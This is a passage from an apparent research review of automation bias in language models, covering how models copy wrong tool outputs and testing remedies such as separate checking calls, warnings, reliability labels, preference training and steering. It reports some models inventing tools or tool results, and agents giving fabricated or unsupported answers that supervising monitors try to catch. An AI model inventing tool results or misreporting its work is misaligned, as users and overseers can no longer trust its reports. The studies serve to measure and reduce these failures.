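A tool can also replace a model's reasoning when the tool's output is correct. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, gave seven models 1,000 competition problems in mathematics, with and without a tool that runs Python code. They selected problems for which code is useful but can't provide a full solution. One problem was to find the smallest possible value of a quantity. The model derived the value step by step without the tool, but with it, the model found the value by numerical search and never showed that nothing smaller was possible.

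Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the tool. A separate comparison of the reasoning used only solutions that reached the right answer. Those written with the tool left out 48.8% of the steps in a reference solution, compared with 46.2% for those written without it. A program that grades individual steps scored them 71.1%, against 76.7% for those written without it. GPT-5, as judge, preferred the solution written without the tool in 52.4% of comparisons. Arithmetic errors became rarer with the tool, but errors of logic and unsupported assumptions became more common.

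The average differences are small, and the judge preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions when that model had the tool. The gap generally widened as models made more tool calls. Harder problems probably need more calls, which may explain part of that trend. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found that code replaced reasoning in 54.3% of them.

When a model relies on a tool instead of reasoning, someone who wants only the final number gets a more accurate answer. The danger is that a model that hasn't derived its own answer has nothing to check the tool's against. The study didn't include wrong tool outputs, so we can't tell from it whether the models that reason least are also the most easily misled. Those models did replace their own search for evidence with a tool's output, which is half of the definition of automation bias.

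### What might training contribute?

Models of the same size can defer to different degrees. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has as many parameters as its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B, but was trained differently. Kawada and Kellis found that, on word problems with a suggested answer, the newer model gave that answer in 25,322 of 77,242 trials and the older one in 34,564. The newer model was also much more sensitive to a wrong last digit in a tool output. Training evidently matters, but this comparison doesn't show which part of it is responsible.

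Models learn to use tools from examples in which the tool is presumably right most of the time, so training would strengthen the habit of copying its output. This explanation is plausible because, as Yang and colleagues point out, benchmarks for tool use mostly assume correct outputs. Nobody seems to have tested it directly by training two copies of a model on examples that differ only in how often the tool is wrong. Adding a few examples in which the tool is wrong doesn't reliably undo the habit. After further training that included such examples, two of the three models that Yang and colleagues tried adopted the tool's output more often.

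There is more evidence that training teaches models to rely on their context in general. *Represented but misread* found that models gave a stated base rate too little weight before assistant training and too much afterwards, although this result concerns base rates, not tool outputs. Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 parameters to reduce agreement with users, and this also affected deference to tools, which links the two. The altered models could still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in their context, so the removed parameters seem to support accepting claims rather than every use of context. This result doesn't show when in training the models acquired the tendency to accept claims.

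Rewarding models for correct final answers may also lead them to defer. If a model earns the same reward for copying a correct output as for checking it, the reward doesn't favor checking. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) show in *The Reasoning Trap* that such training can make a model more likely to invent tools or their results. They asked Qwen2.5 7B questions that it couldn't answer without a tool, such as the current time in a particular village, and gave it no tool. It invented a tool or a result 34.8% of the time. This rate rose to 90.2% after training that rewarded success on tool tasks and required written reasoning first, but only to 41.4% after the same training without the reasoning step. Training on school mathematics, without tools, also made this problem worse.

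This evidence is only indirect, because inventing a tool's output is a different failure from believing a wrong one. In the most relevant test, Yang and colleagues rewarded three models for right final answers after both right and wrong search results, and the rate at which each model adopted the results changed by less than three percentage points. But those models had already finished their main training, and including wrong results meant the training rewarded resisting them, which ordinary training may not do. It remains a conjecture that final-answer rewards cause deference.

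Training doesn't always lead to deference, either. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 mathematical solutions written with tools. Among the wrong solutions, 40% to 60% contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the tool output, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. This is consistent with the formula, since a model that is nearly certain of its answer after reasoning can keep it even at a low weight.

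### Does a good record reduce checking?

People monitored an automatic routine less closely after it had been constantly reliable for about 20 minutes. The nearest equivalent for a model would be a run of correct outputs from the other system in its context, and several studies have looked at how models respond to one.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) had models play repeated games in which they could check a teammate's work. Claude Opus made 4.9 checks per game with no history, but only 1.3 when it had a memory of earlier games and a teammate who was always reliable. GPT-5.1 fell from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini Flash hardly changed, and still made almost six checks per game when one of its teammates had been right in every round. The models that cut back may have been behaving sensibly, since a proven partner needs less checking.

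Models can also judge peers well by their track records. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models used past interactions to identify the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions. When checks have an explicit price, models' usual mistake is to buy too many. The seven models Chu and Huang tested bought 108 unnecessary tests in one group of scenarios, and 61 of those could not have improved any later decision even if they had been free.

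None of these studies measured how often a model adopts a wrong output after a run of right ones, so it is still unclear whether models become complacent. Some increase in trust after such a run would be reasonable. After 20 right outputs in a row, a user who began with no idea of the tool's accuracy should expect the next output to be right about 95% of the time. Complacency would mean trusting the tool more than that, or skipping a check that takes almost no effort. A related danger is that a model keeps using a tool that has stopped working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) is designed to measure this by changing which group of tools is reliable partway through a session.

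### Attention, effort and authority

Psychologists explain automation bias in people by divided attention, saved effort, and a transfer of authority or responsibility to the machine. Divided attention fits models least well. People caught failures easily when monitoring was their only task, but models accept wrong results even when their only task is a single multiplication. A tool's output may still affect where a model looks for problems, as false assurances about code seem to do, but the model is then more like an operator who considers the matter settled than one who is busy elsewhere.

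Saving effort seems a more promising explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the human preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias, and most of the models that Kawada and Kellis tested wrote almost nothing before repeating an answer they could have checked. But a model has no discomfort to avoid, so a short answer is more likely a habit from training. If rewards for final answers encourage copying, models would act like people who cut corners, but without the same motive. Models also don't always save effort, since some request useless checks and many call a faulty executor again.

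The authority explanation has the most support. Kawada and Kellis varied how a user presented a wrong number, and all nine models adopted it more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points. The name of the tool made little difference. A model could have learned to favour computed answers by imitating people's writing, or from training examples in which tools were right, but these experiments don't show which.

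People may defer to avoid responsibility, but this explanation is harder to apply to models. Radiology trainees sometimes graded an image correctly and then followed a wrong risk estimate when choosing treatment. Similarly, the Qwen3 models wrote the right number but reported the executor's instead. The trainees may have wanted to leave the decision to someone else, but there is no evidence that models want this.

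Human fatigue has no direct counterpart in language models. Participants in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) checked intermediate results early in a session but accepted plausible ones later, which the paper attributes partly to tiredness. Their trust in the system also rose. A model that starts each fraud review with an empty context is unaffected by how many cases it has already reviewed. Its behaviour can still change during a single long session, but the cause would be the text accumulated in its context, and researchers can test that by removing the text.

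## Does judging first or checking separately help?

Most models that adopt a faulty solution to a logic puzzle reject the same solution when asked only whether it is valid. This suggests two possible remedies, both of which researchers first tried on people. The model could judge the case before it sees the tool output, or a separate step could check the output before the model relies on it.

### Judging before seeing the advice

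*Cognitive forcing* makes people form their own judgment before they see an aid's advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules about considering an alternative diagnosis serve a similar purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "forcing" designs, which delay an AI's suggestion or hide it until requested, on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately.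 The forcing designs made people answer first and then revise, made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or showed it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient picked, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient picked, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the share of people who picked the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. But people who saw no suggestion still did far better on questions the AI got wrong, and forcing hardly changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain.

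The experiment also can't show that answering first was what helped, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. An earlier study that Buçinca and colleagues cite is better evidence for answering first. In that study, people made better decisions when they saw the recommendation after deciding unaided.

People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A company can ignore this problem when the user is a language model, because it will follow a tedious procedure as readily as a quick one.

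Radiologists face a similar choice with software that marks suspicious areas on an image. They can read the image unaided and then switch on the marks, or have the marks in view from the start, which is quicker. Makers of early mammogram software intended the first method, and radiologists were not supposed to drop a finding because the software had not marked it. That rule guards against omission errors if radiologists first read the image as carefully as they would without the software.

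Liu and Gao tried the same order on DeepSeek Chat. The model audited a function without notes, then received the analyser's notes and reconsidered. When the notes gave false assurances, the model found only 5 percentage points more of the flaws than when it had the notes from the start. But judging first made true notes more useful. Accuracy with the full set of true notes rose by 5 points (p = 0.023), whereas adding those notes to an ordinary audit raised accuracy by only 2 points in the main study.

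The order may not explain all of the improvement. The second prompt also described the tool as "sometimes wrong" and instructed the model to quote the code behind each relevant note and to keep its verdict unless a confirmed note gave a concrete reason to change it.

Judging first can protect a correct verdict only if the model reaches one. Without notes, DeepSeek Chat found just 45% of the flaws in the main set. When it has already called a vulnerable function safe, it has no correct verdict to protect from a false assurance. A model may also abandon a correct first answer. In the medical imaging pilot by Roy and colleagues, one Claude model gave up most of its correct first answers after it saw a false finding.

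### Hiding the score

A stricter approach is never to show the model the tool's verdict. Chaughule and colleagues tried this in their money-laundering pipeline by removing every risk score from the judge's prompt and running the fixed rule about linked wallets separately. If the judge and the rule disagreed, or the cited regulations didn't support the judge's flag, the case went to a person.

With the scores hidden, Llama 3.1 8B flagged all 120 cases. Qwen2.5 14B was more selective, but even without seeing the scores, it flagged legitimate transactions 72% of the time when their scores were high and 37% of the time when their scores were low.

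The likely reason is that the score had already shaped the evidence, which another model, the investigator, had gathered with the score in view. To test for this, the researchers ignored the evidence's content and recorded only its form, such as how many wallets the investigator had looked up, how many tool errors it had met, and whether it had run out of steps. Given one high-scoring case and one low-scoring case, a predictor using only these features ranked them correctly 80% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the figure fell to 49%, about chance.

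The score also affected which regulations the judge saw. In a separate set of written cases, the pipeline's searches found 14% of the clauses specific to a case, while searches based on the facts found 52%. The pipeline's searches also returned the same clauses for a violation and its innocent counterpart, so the regulations were unlikely to help the judge tell the two cases apart.

The score may not have caused all of these traces. High-scoring transactions might have more linked wallets, which would lengthen an investigation even if the investigator never saw the score. Running the investigator again without the score would show how much of the difference remains. Either way, a company that wants an independent verdict should hide the score before the first search, rather than waiting until the last step.

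Hiding the score also gave human reviewers more work. With Qwen as the judge, 73% of legitimate cases reached a reviewer, up from 57%. All eight illicit transactions reached one too, up from 45% of the runs on those transactions. With Llama, every case reached a reviewer, so the pipeline no longer filtered out any cases.

### A second reader and a second pilot

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. If neither knows the other's opinion, a cancer goes undetected only when both miss it, though both may well miss a faint tumour. Two readers also raise more false alarms than one, so programmes often settle disagreements by discussion or with a third reader.

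A second person seems to help much less when both people depend on the same aid. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka (2000) tested whether crews make fewer automation errors than individuals by comparing 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone in the simplified cockpit. According to Skitka's report to NASA, one member of each pair steered and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while solving two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

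On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed events at that rate independently, a pair would miss only about 0.6 of the six. But the pairs did not miss significantly fewer events or follow significantly fewer wrong instructions than the individuals. A parallel NASA study found that professional two-person crews made these errors too, although it did not include pilots working alone for comparison.

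The multiplication problems may explain some of this, since people neglect monitoring when they have other work. The two students also shared the same aid, which stayed silent for both. If both stopped watching the gauges because they expected an announcement, the second student added very little. Double reading could similarly lose some of its value if both radiologists followed the same software.

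### Asking a model to check each claim

A program can call a language model once to check the tool output and again to decide. Liu and Gao compared this with several ways of encouraging checks within a single prompt. The table shows the change in the share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek Chat detected when the notes contained false assurances. Liu and Gao tested the first four strategies on the main set of functions and the rest on a development set.

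| Strategy | First test | Test on new code |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 points | – |
| Delete all assurances | No effect | – |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | +18 points | +8 points |
| Print each cited line of code beside the note | No effect | – |
| Check claims in a separate call and remove refuted ones | +6 points | – |
| Check claims in a separate call and show refuted ones | +13 points | +12 points |
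| Judge first without notes | +5 points | – |
| Judge first, then see the checked notes with refuted claims shown | +6 points | – |

The model didn't use the contradiction between a false assurance and the line it cited, even when the prompt included that line. For example, if a note cited line 12 as checking a number, the prompt also included line 12, which only returned −1. This should have made the false assurance easy to catch, but the model evidently didn't compare the two.

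Rewording the assurances takes little effort, but its benefit is uncertain. Instead of stating that a condition "holds here", each assurance began "to verify: the tool reports". Detection first rose from 64% to 82%, with 16 functions gained and one lost. On 192 new pairs, it rose only from 38% to 45%, with ten gained and five lost, which could easily be chance (p = 0.30). Luck had probably inflated the first result, because Liu and Gao picked the best of four strategies using the same functions on which they measured its success. False assurances also did less damage on the new pairs, so there was less for any remedy to recover.

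The second approach, separate checking, uses two model calls. In the first call, the model receives the function and a numbered list of the analyser's claims. It must quote the code that decides each claim and mark the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. In the second call, it audits the function with the confirmed and unclear claims, and with the refuted claims listed under a heading that marks them as contradicted by the code.

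Liu and Gao fixed the strategy and their hypotheses before the final test, which they ran once on 300 new pairs. DeepSeek Chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002), and its accuracy with true notes did not change. Qwen Plus's detection rate rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances (p = 0.13) and fell by 5 points with true notes, but neither change was statistically significant.

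This is the best evidence that a remedy of this kind works on a language model, but it is one clear success in two models. It also doesn't show that separate checking is much better than rewording. The gains on new code were 12 and 8 points, and the test of rewording had fewer than half as many vulnerable functions, so a real effect would have been harder to detect.

Separate checking also seems to have done more than cancel the false assurances. On the same functions, DeepSeek Chat found 66% of the flaws with false notes and a separate check, compared with about 60% with true notes. This may be because the false notes all concerned operations close to the flaw, so the model could use the list of missing safety checks to locate it. That would also explain why showing the refuted claims helped more than removing them. A real analyser's mistakes may not point to flaws as reliably.

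As a checker, DeepSeek Chat wrongly rejected nearly half of the true concerns. In the two-call procedure, the auditor would then read that the code contradicts those concerns. A company could avoid this by checking only the assurances, since models already tend to question alarms, but Liu and Gao did not test that version.

### What can the checker see?

A check is useful only if it draws on something besides the output it is checking. The hourly plot on the Royal Majesty did not. Liu and Gao's checker was the same model as the auditor, but it could catch false notes because it compared them with the code. A different model that saw only the notes could only have noticed that they were inconsistent or implausible.

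In a run before the main experiments, Bronder let Claude Opus 5 check an item's colour code with a second tool that was always right. The model called this tool in all 144 conversations and then gave the correct code every time, including in the 96 conversations where Bronder had planted a wrong one.

This experiment does not show that access to a checker cures over-reliance. The prompt included an invitation to use the tool, checking had no downside, and the wording and available tools differed from those of the later experiments. The model also had no information of its own about the codes, so it could only choose between two sources. It chose the right one, but the experiment did not show what it would have done if the checker had been wrong.

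Kaynar and colleagues built a more elaborate checker for agents whose tools fail. Once an error had appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed the agent's work after each step and could send it a correction. When the agent submitted an answer, ordinary code checked whether any of the answer's main figures appeared in the tool outputs, and recalculated simple totals, averages and counts. If the answer passed, the model checked whether it addressed the original question. The agent could revise a failed answer once.

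This monitor raised the share of right answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered the share of wrong or unsupported ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama agents improved most. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer wrong answers with the monitor, but also fewer right ones. The monitor's prompt included instructions on how to recover from each kind of fault, so some of the improvement may have come from a stronger model's advice rather than from the checks.

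The code was there because simply asking the supervising model whether an answer was fabricated, as an earlier version did, added little. Of the model's 118 vetoes in that version, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The model often had no way to tell which answers were right.

The monitor helped least with partial data, the fault that misled agents most often. Wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never intervened during the work because no error message had appeared. The final checks couldn't help much either, because if a database returns half of the rows and the agent adds them up correctly, the total matches everything the checker can see.

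These checks compare the agent's figures with its tools' outputs, so they can catch a figure the agent invents but not a wrong one that a tool returns. They might even encourage the agent to defer to a faulty tool. Suppose a code executor wrongly returns 230 and the agent correctly reports 200 from its own calculation. Since 200 appears in no tool output, the check could reject the right answer and prompt the agent to revise it. Kaynar and colleagues did not test this case, but anyone using such a monitor to reduce over-reliance should test it.

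A program can also choose which source to use, instead of leaving that choice to the agent. Wang and Vemuri tried a simple program of this kind with their paper-sorting agents. If the known subjects of a paper's neighbours in the citation network agreed strongly enough, the program used the answer from an agent that had looked up those subjects. Otherwise, it used the answer from the agent with the classifier.

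| Papers whose neighbours | Agent with the classifier | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely share their subject | 29% | 18% |
| Sometimes share their subject | 44% | 41% |
| Mostly share their subject | 71% | 83% |
| All papers | 48.1% | 47.5% |

The gate helped on papers that resemble their neighbours but lost slightly more on the others. It could not detect when a paper's neighbours agreed with one another but belonged to a different field from the paper. An early test on a single sample had suggested an overall gain of 7 points, but this gain disappeared with five samples.

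A trained version of the gate, which also used the classifier's confidence and the paper's number of links, reached only 49.6%. Both gates relied largely on the same citation links and known subjects that the classifier had learned from, which may be why they were poor at predicting when it would fail. A reader of the paper's full text might do better, because the classifier never had that text.

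### Is the extra check worth its cost?

Liu and Gao's procedure doubles the number of calls, although the checking call produces a short answer. Judging first also takes two turns instead of one. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor made 6.4 supervising calls per run on average, in addition to the agent's 11 steps, and used a stronger model than any of the agents.

The benefit depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose one in a hundred vulnerable functions comes with a false assurance like those in the experiment. Of 1,000 vulnerable functions, ten would have a false assurance, and a gain of 12 points on those ten would mean finding about one more flaw. The company would pay for an extra call on each of the 1,000 functions, and for many more calls on functions without flaws.

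With a tool that reliable, side effects on the other 990 functions matter more than the gain. If checking lowered detection on those functions by just 0.12 points, the company would miss as many additional flaws as it gained. Liu and Gao measured no change in DeepSeek Chat's accuracy with true notes, but their 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 5, so they could not have detected a loss that small. Separate checking is easier to justify when the tool is often wrong or when one missed flaw would cost far more than a thousand calls.

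## Do warnings, reliability labels and training help?

A separate check requires at least one extra call for every case. A warning adds only a sentence to the prompt, and a company has to do the training only once, so both would be efficient ways to reduce over-reliance if they worked. So far they have had modest effects on people and models, and some also make the user doubt a tool when it is right.

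### Telling the user to check

When Skitka compared pairs of students with students working alone, she also varied what they learned about the aid beforehand. All of them knew that it could be wrong. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they must. A third group also had to check, but Skitka first explained that people tend to over-rely on such aids, and described omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

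On average, students who could check followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, and those who had to check followed 3.31. Those who had learned about the bias followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. The word "Verify" made no difference. Nothing reduced how many events students missed when the aid was silent, even though those who had learned about the bias had been told to keep watching the instruments at such times.

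In Skitka's study, explaining the problem worked better than ordering people to check, but students who knew about the bias still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's result is consistent with that if "prevented" means eliminated. The trial in Pakistan is also consistent with it, because physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on language models still did worse when the advice contained errors.

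Yang and colleagues gave six models instructions of this kind. The "compare" instruction was to weigh tool outputs against the model's own knowledge and the constraints of the task. "Verify" was to investigate conflicting outputs with more tool calls, and "disclose" was to report conflicts and explain the basis for the answer. In the table, accuracy is the share of right answers when the tool was right, and adoption is the share of wrong outputs that the models repeated.

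| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Summaries: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Summaries: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

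The "verify" instruction worked best overall, because it lowered adoption for every tool without lowering average accuracy. It had only a small effect on search, though, and the models still repeated 70% of the wrong answers. A second search in this experiment returned more altered pages, so checking could hardly help unless the model also relied on its memory. A model could have exposed the faulty code executor more easily by running a sum with an obvious answer. The same instruction might help an agent more if it had a second, independent source.

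Kraishan tested a vaguer request, a line in the prompt asking the model to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, one with extra reasoning and one without, treated well-formed wrong values as problems in 59.6% of trials with the line and 60.6% without it. The line did not ask the model to look anything up, so it was unlikely to expose a wrong value that looked plausible. Kraishan contrasts this with the 2024 study of faulty tools, in which a short disclaimer did help. The models in that study had to judge a single output on request, whereas Kraishan's agents had a longer task to finish.

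### Telling a model to disregard a score

A warning can also concern particular information in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether telling GPT-4.1 to disregard any previous scores, attempt numbers and notes about revision affected how it graded one summary from 0 to 5. Adding a low previous score and a note that the text was a revision lowered the average grade by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. The drop was 0.63 when the model had to analyse each grading criterion step by step before choosing a grade.

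With the warning, the model's grades no longer rose with the previous score. But it still graded the summary lower whenever the extra information was present. It may have ignored the previous score but still considered that an earlier version had failed. A developer who tested only whether grades followed the previous score would have wrongly concluded that the warning had solved the problem.

The same warning worked better on the messaging campaigns, where the model had to choose one of three labels. Without the warning, a wrong earlier label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it was shown the label. The model switched from a right answer to the wrong label in 7 of 163 cases with the warning, compared with 17 of 167 without it. Step-by-step reasoning brought no clear improvement, as the model still switched in 20 of 149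 cases.

The older classifier got 222 items wrong. When GPT-4.1 saw the classifier's label, it corrected 25 of these errors without the warning and 50 with it. With the warning and no label, it corrected 66. Leaving out the label still worked better, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend it wherever the workflow allows.

### Making the user answerable

People may check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions to someone, but the evidence is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they varied this for pilots. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later found, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for other parts of the task.

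*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an automated aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. This suggests that accountable students were better at compensating for the less reliable aid's mistakes.

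Just reminding people that they are responsible for a decision seems to help less, and it doesn't tell them where the aid is likely to fail. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports on a hiring experiment in which emphasising participants' responsibility for the final choice did not help. Informing them about the AI's error rates and built-in biases did help, as did showing ratings on several factors instead of a single score.

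It is unclear what accountability would mean for a language model. A prompt can state that an auditor will read the answer, but the model doesn't face a reprimand afterwards. Shapira and colleagues found that telling models who would see their answers hardly changed how far a user's false belief swayed them. The experiment tested users' opinions, so it is only indirect evidence about tool outputs.

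### Showing how reliable the tool is

Skitka also ran three experiments with written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant. In each, a computer recommended one thing and the gauges indicated another, and participants could see each source's reliability, for example 99%, 80% or 50%. Participants showed no general preference for the computer. In the aircraft scenario, they followed whichever source was more reliable.

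In the car and reactor scenarios, participants also tended to favour whichever source recommended action. They were especially willing to shut down the reactor when wrongly leaving it running could release radioactivity. This preference for action is often sensible, but it could be mistaken for automation bias in any experiment where the aid recommends actions and the gauges show that all is well.

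Skitka concluded from written scenarios that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look for contrary evidence, and that they use it sensibly when they are shown it. But reading a scenario is much easier than watching instruments while steering. The students in her simulated cockpit could see reliable gauges and still often followed the aid's wrong instructions. Knowing how reliable each source is may help only if a person compares the sources when deciding.

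An aid can also show its confidence in each answer. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that people followed an AI's predictions more when its confidence was high, but people's final decisions were no more accurate. Rejecting a doubtful prediction helps only if the person has a better one, and the researchers suggested that better-adjusted trust is not enough when people have too little knowledge that the AI lacks.

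A more serious drawback of explanations is that they can make wrong advice more convincing. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a 2021 paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions from a law-school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that the effect of explanations depends largely on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. People have little reason to study an explanation if that takes as long as doing the task themselves. In the paper's maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made errors easy to spot.

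Tools for language models could apply the same idea. A database could return the total number of matching rows along with the rows, so an agent that received only half of them could easily notice. But models don't always use such evidence. Liu and Gao printed the cited line of code beside each false assurance, and this did not help DeepSeek Chat at all.

Yang and colleagues added a source name or a reliability rating to search results that supported a wrong answer, and told the six models to consider this label. With neither the label nor the instruction, the models adopted 75.4% of the wrong answers.

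| Label | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2% |
| Source: Reddit | 72.0% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |
| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability: 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Reliability: Low | 70.3% |
| Reliability: High | 74.9% |

A "Low" label reduced adoption in all six models, but the models adopted results rated 0.10 almost as often as results rated 0.95, though the lower-rated results should carry far less weight. The instruction to consider the labels may account for part of the fall under "Low", because adoption also fell under "High" in two models, from 81.4% without a label to 74.6% in GPT-OSS 20B and from 72.0% to 68.1% in GPT-5.4 mini. In the other four models, "High" raised adoption by 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points compared with no label, so a mistaken "High" could slightly increase the adoption of wrong results.

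The study's design limited how much labels could help. Every search result supported the same wrong answer, so a low rating could not direct the model to a better source. The model also had no information in the prompt about how reliable its own memory was, whereas Skitka's participants had reliability figures for both the automated aid and the alternative. Labels might help more in ordinary searches, where results disagree, but the search provider would first have to know which results deserve a low rating.

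### Practice with a tool that fails

Warning people that an aid can fail has less effect than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. All the students knew the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during practice, when it missed two of ten faults.

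In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among students who had only heard about failures, 80% did not notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the rates were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one failure what the others had learned in practice. Each group had only about a dozen students, but the difference between 80% and 18% is hard to attribute to chance.

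Practice with missed faults did not protect students against wrong advice. At the end of the test, the aid misdiagnosed a fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, in roughly equal numbers from both groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people who had practiced with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. People seem to learn which function of an aid to distrust, so their practice needs to include each kind of failure.

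About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair (only three or four people) had looked up every reading they needed to refute the diagnosis. This counts against Skitka's view that the problem is mainly a failure to look.

### Training models to resist

The closest equivalent for a model is further training on examples in which the tool is wrong. Yang and colleagues tried several training methods on three open models, using factual questions and artificial search results. One method trained the model to imitate successful answers, including some given despite a wrong search result. Another, *preference training*, showed the model two answers to the same wrong result and trained it to favour the one that did not follow that result. A third rewarded correct answers, whether the search results were right or wrong. Each cell in the table gives the model's accuracy when the search results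 were right, then how often it adopted wrong results.

| Model | Before | Imitation | Preference training | Reward for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 92.8% / 83.1% | 90.7% / 78.6% | 91.1% / 78.4% | 92.1% / 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.5% / 68.8% | 85.6% / 78.6% | 93.8% / 67.4% | 94.7% / 71.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.5% / 67.2% | 91.9% / 71.6% | 95.2% / 66.1% | 95.5% / 68.1% |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, and in two of them the reduction was under two points. Training models to imitate only successful answers to right results also reduced accuracy in every model. In a separate test on Gemma 4 12B, Yang and colleagues used distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's assessment of the learning model's answers. Adoption rose and accuracy fell at all three stages they measured.

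One likely difficulty is that the wrong search results read just like correct ones. If a model doesn't know the answer, nothing in the text helps it tell them apart, so training can teach it to trust search results less in general, but not which ones to reject. Larger training runs, or examples with detectable errors, might work better.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used preference training to discourage GPT-4.1 from substituting a code tool's output for a mathematical argument. The tool itself worked correctly. They paired well-reasoned solutions with rewritten versions that relied on the tool but reached the same results. They also tried a one-sentence instruction to treat code and its output "only as helpful hints".

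| GPT-4.1 | Right answers | Reference steps missing | Score for individual steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 24.6% | 48.1% | 88.6% |
| With the tool | 27.0% | 49.9% | 85.9% |
| With the tool and the instruction | 25.1% | 49.4% | 82.9% |
| With the tool, after preference training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

After preference training, the solutions left out fewer steps, and in 58.2% of comparisons GPT-5, as judge, preferred them to those the original model produced with the tool. Correct answers rose by only six problems in 1,000, which could easily be chance, and the score for individual steps fell. The training seems to have made the arguments more complete without making each step more reliable. The study doesn't show whether the trained model would reject a wrong result.

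### Changing a model's internal activity

Yang and colleagues also tried *activation steering*, which alters a model's internal activity while it writes. They measured how this activity differed, on average, between wrong and right results from the code executor. They then added a multiple of that difference to the model's activity, which pushed it towards its usual state after a wrong result.

On 100 new problems, a gentle push made Qwen3 30B repeat fewer wrong results and solve more problems, and it did no harm when the executor was right. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 4 31B also repeated fewer wrong results, but their accuracy did not improve to match, presumably because they often replaced the executor's wrong number with another wrong number. The strongest push reduced all three models' accuracy even when the executor was right.

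The method needs access to the model's internals, and a setting that suits one model may not suit another. It might also depend on the artificial errors in this experiment, because both the measured difference and the success of the probes may partly reflect numbers that look odd rather than numbers that are wrong.

### Facts and instructions in tool outputs

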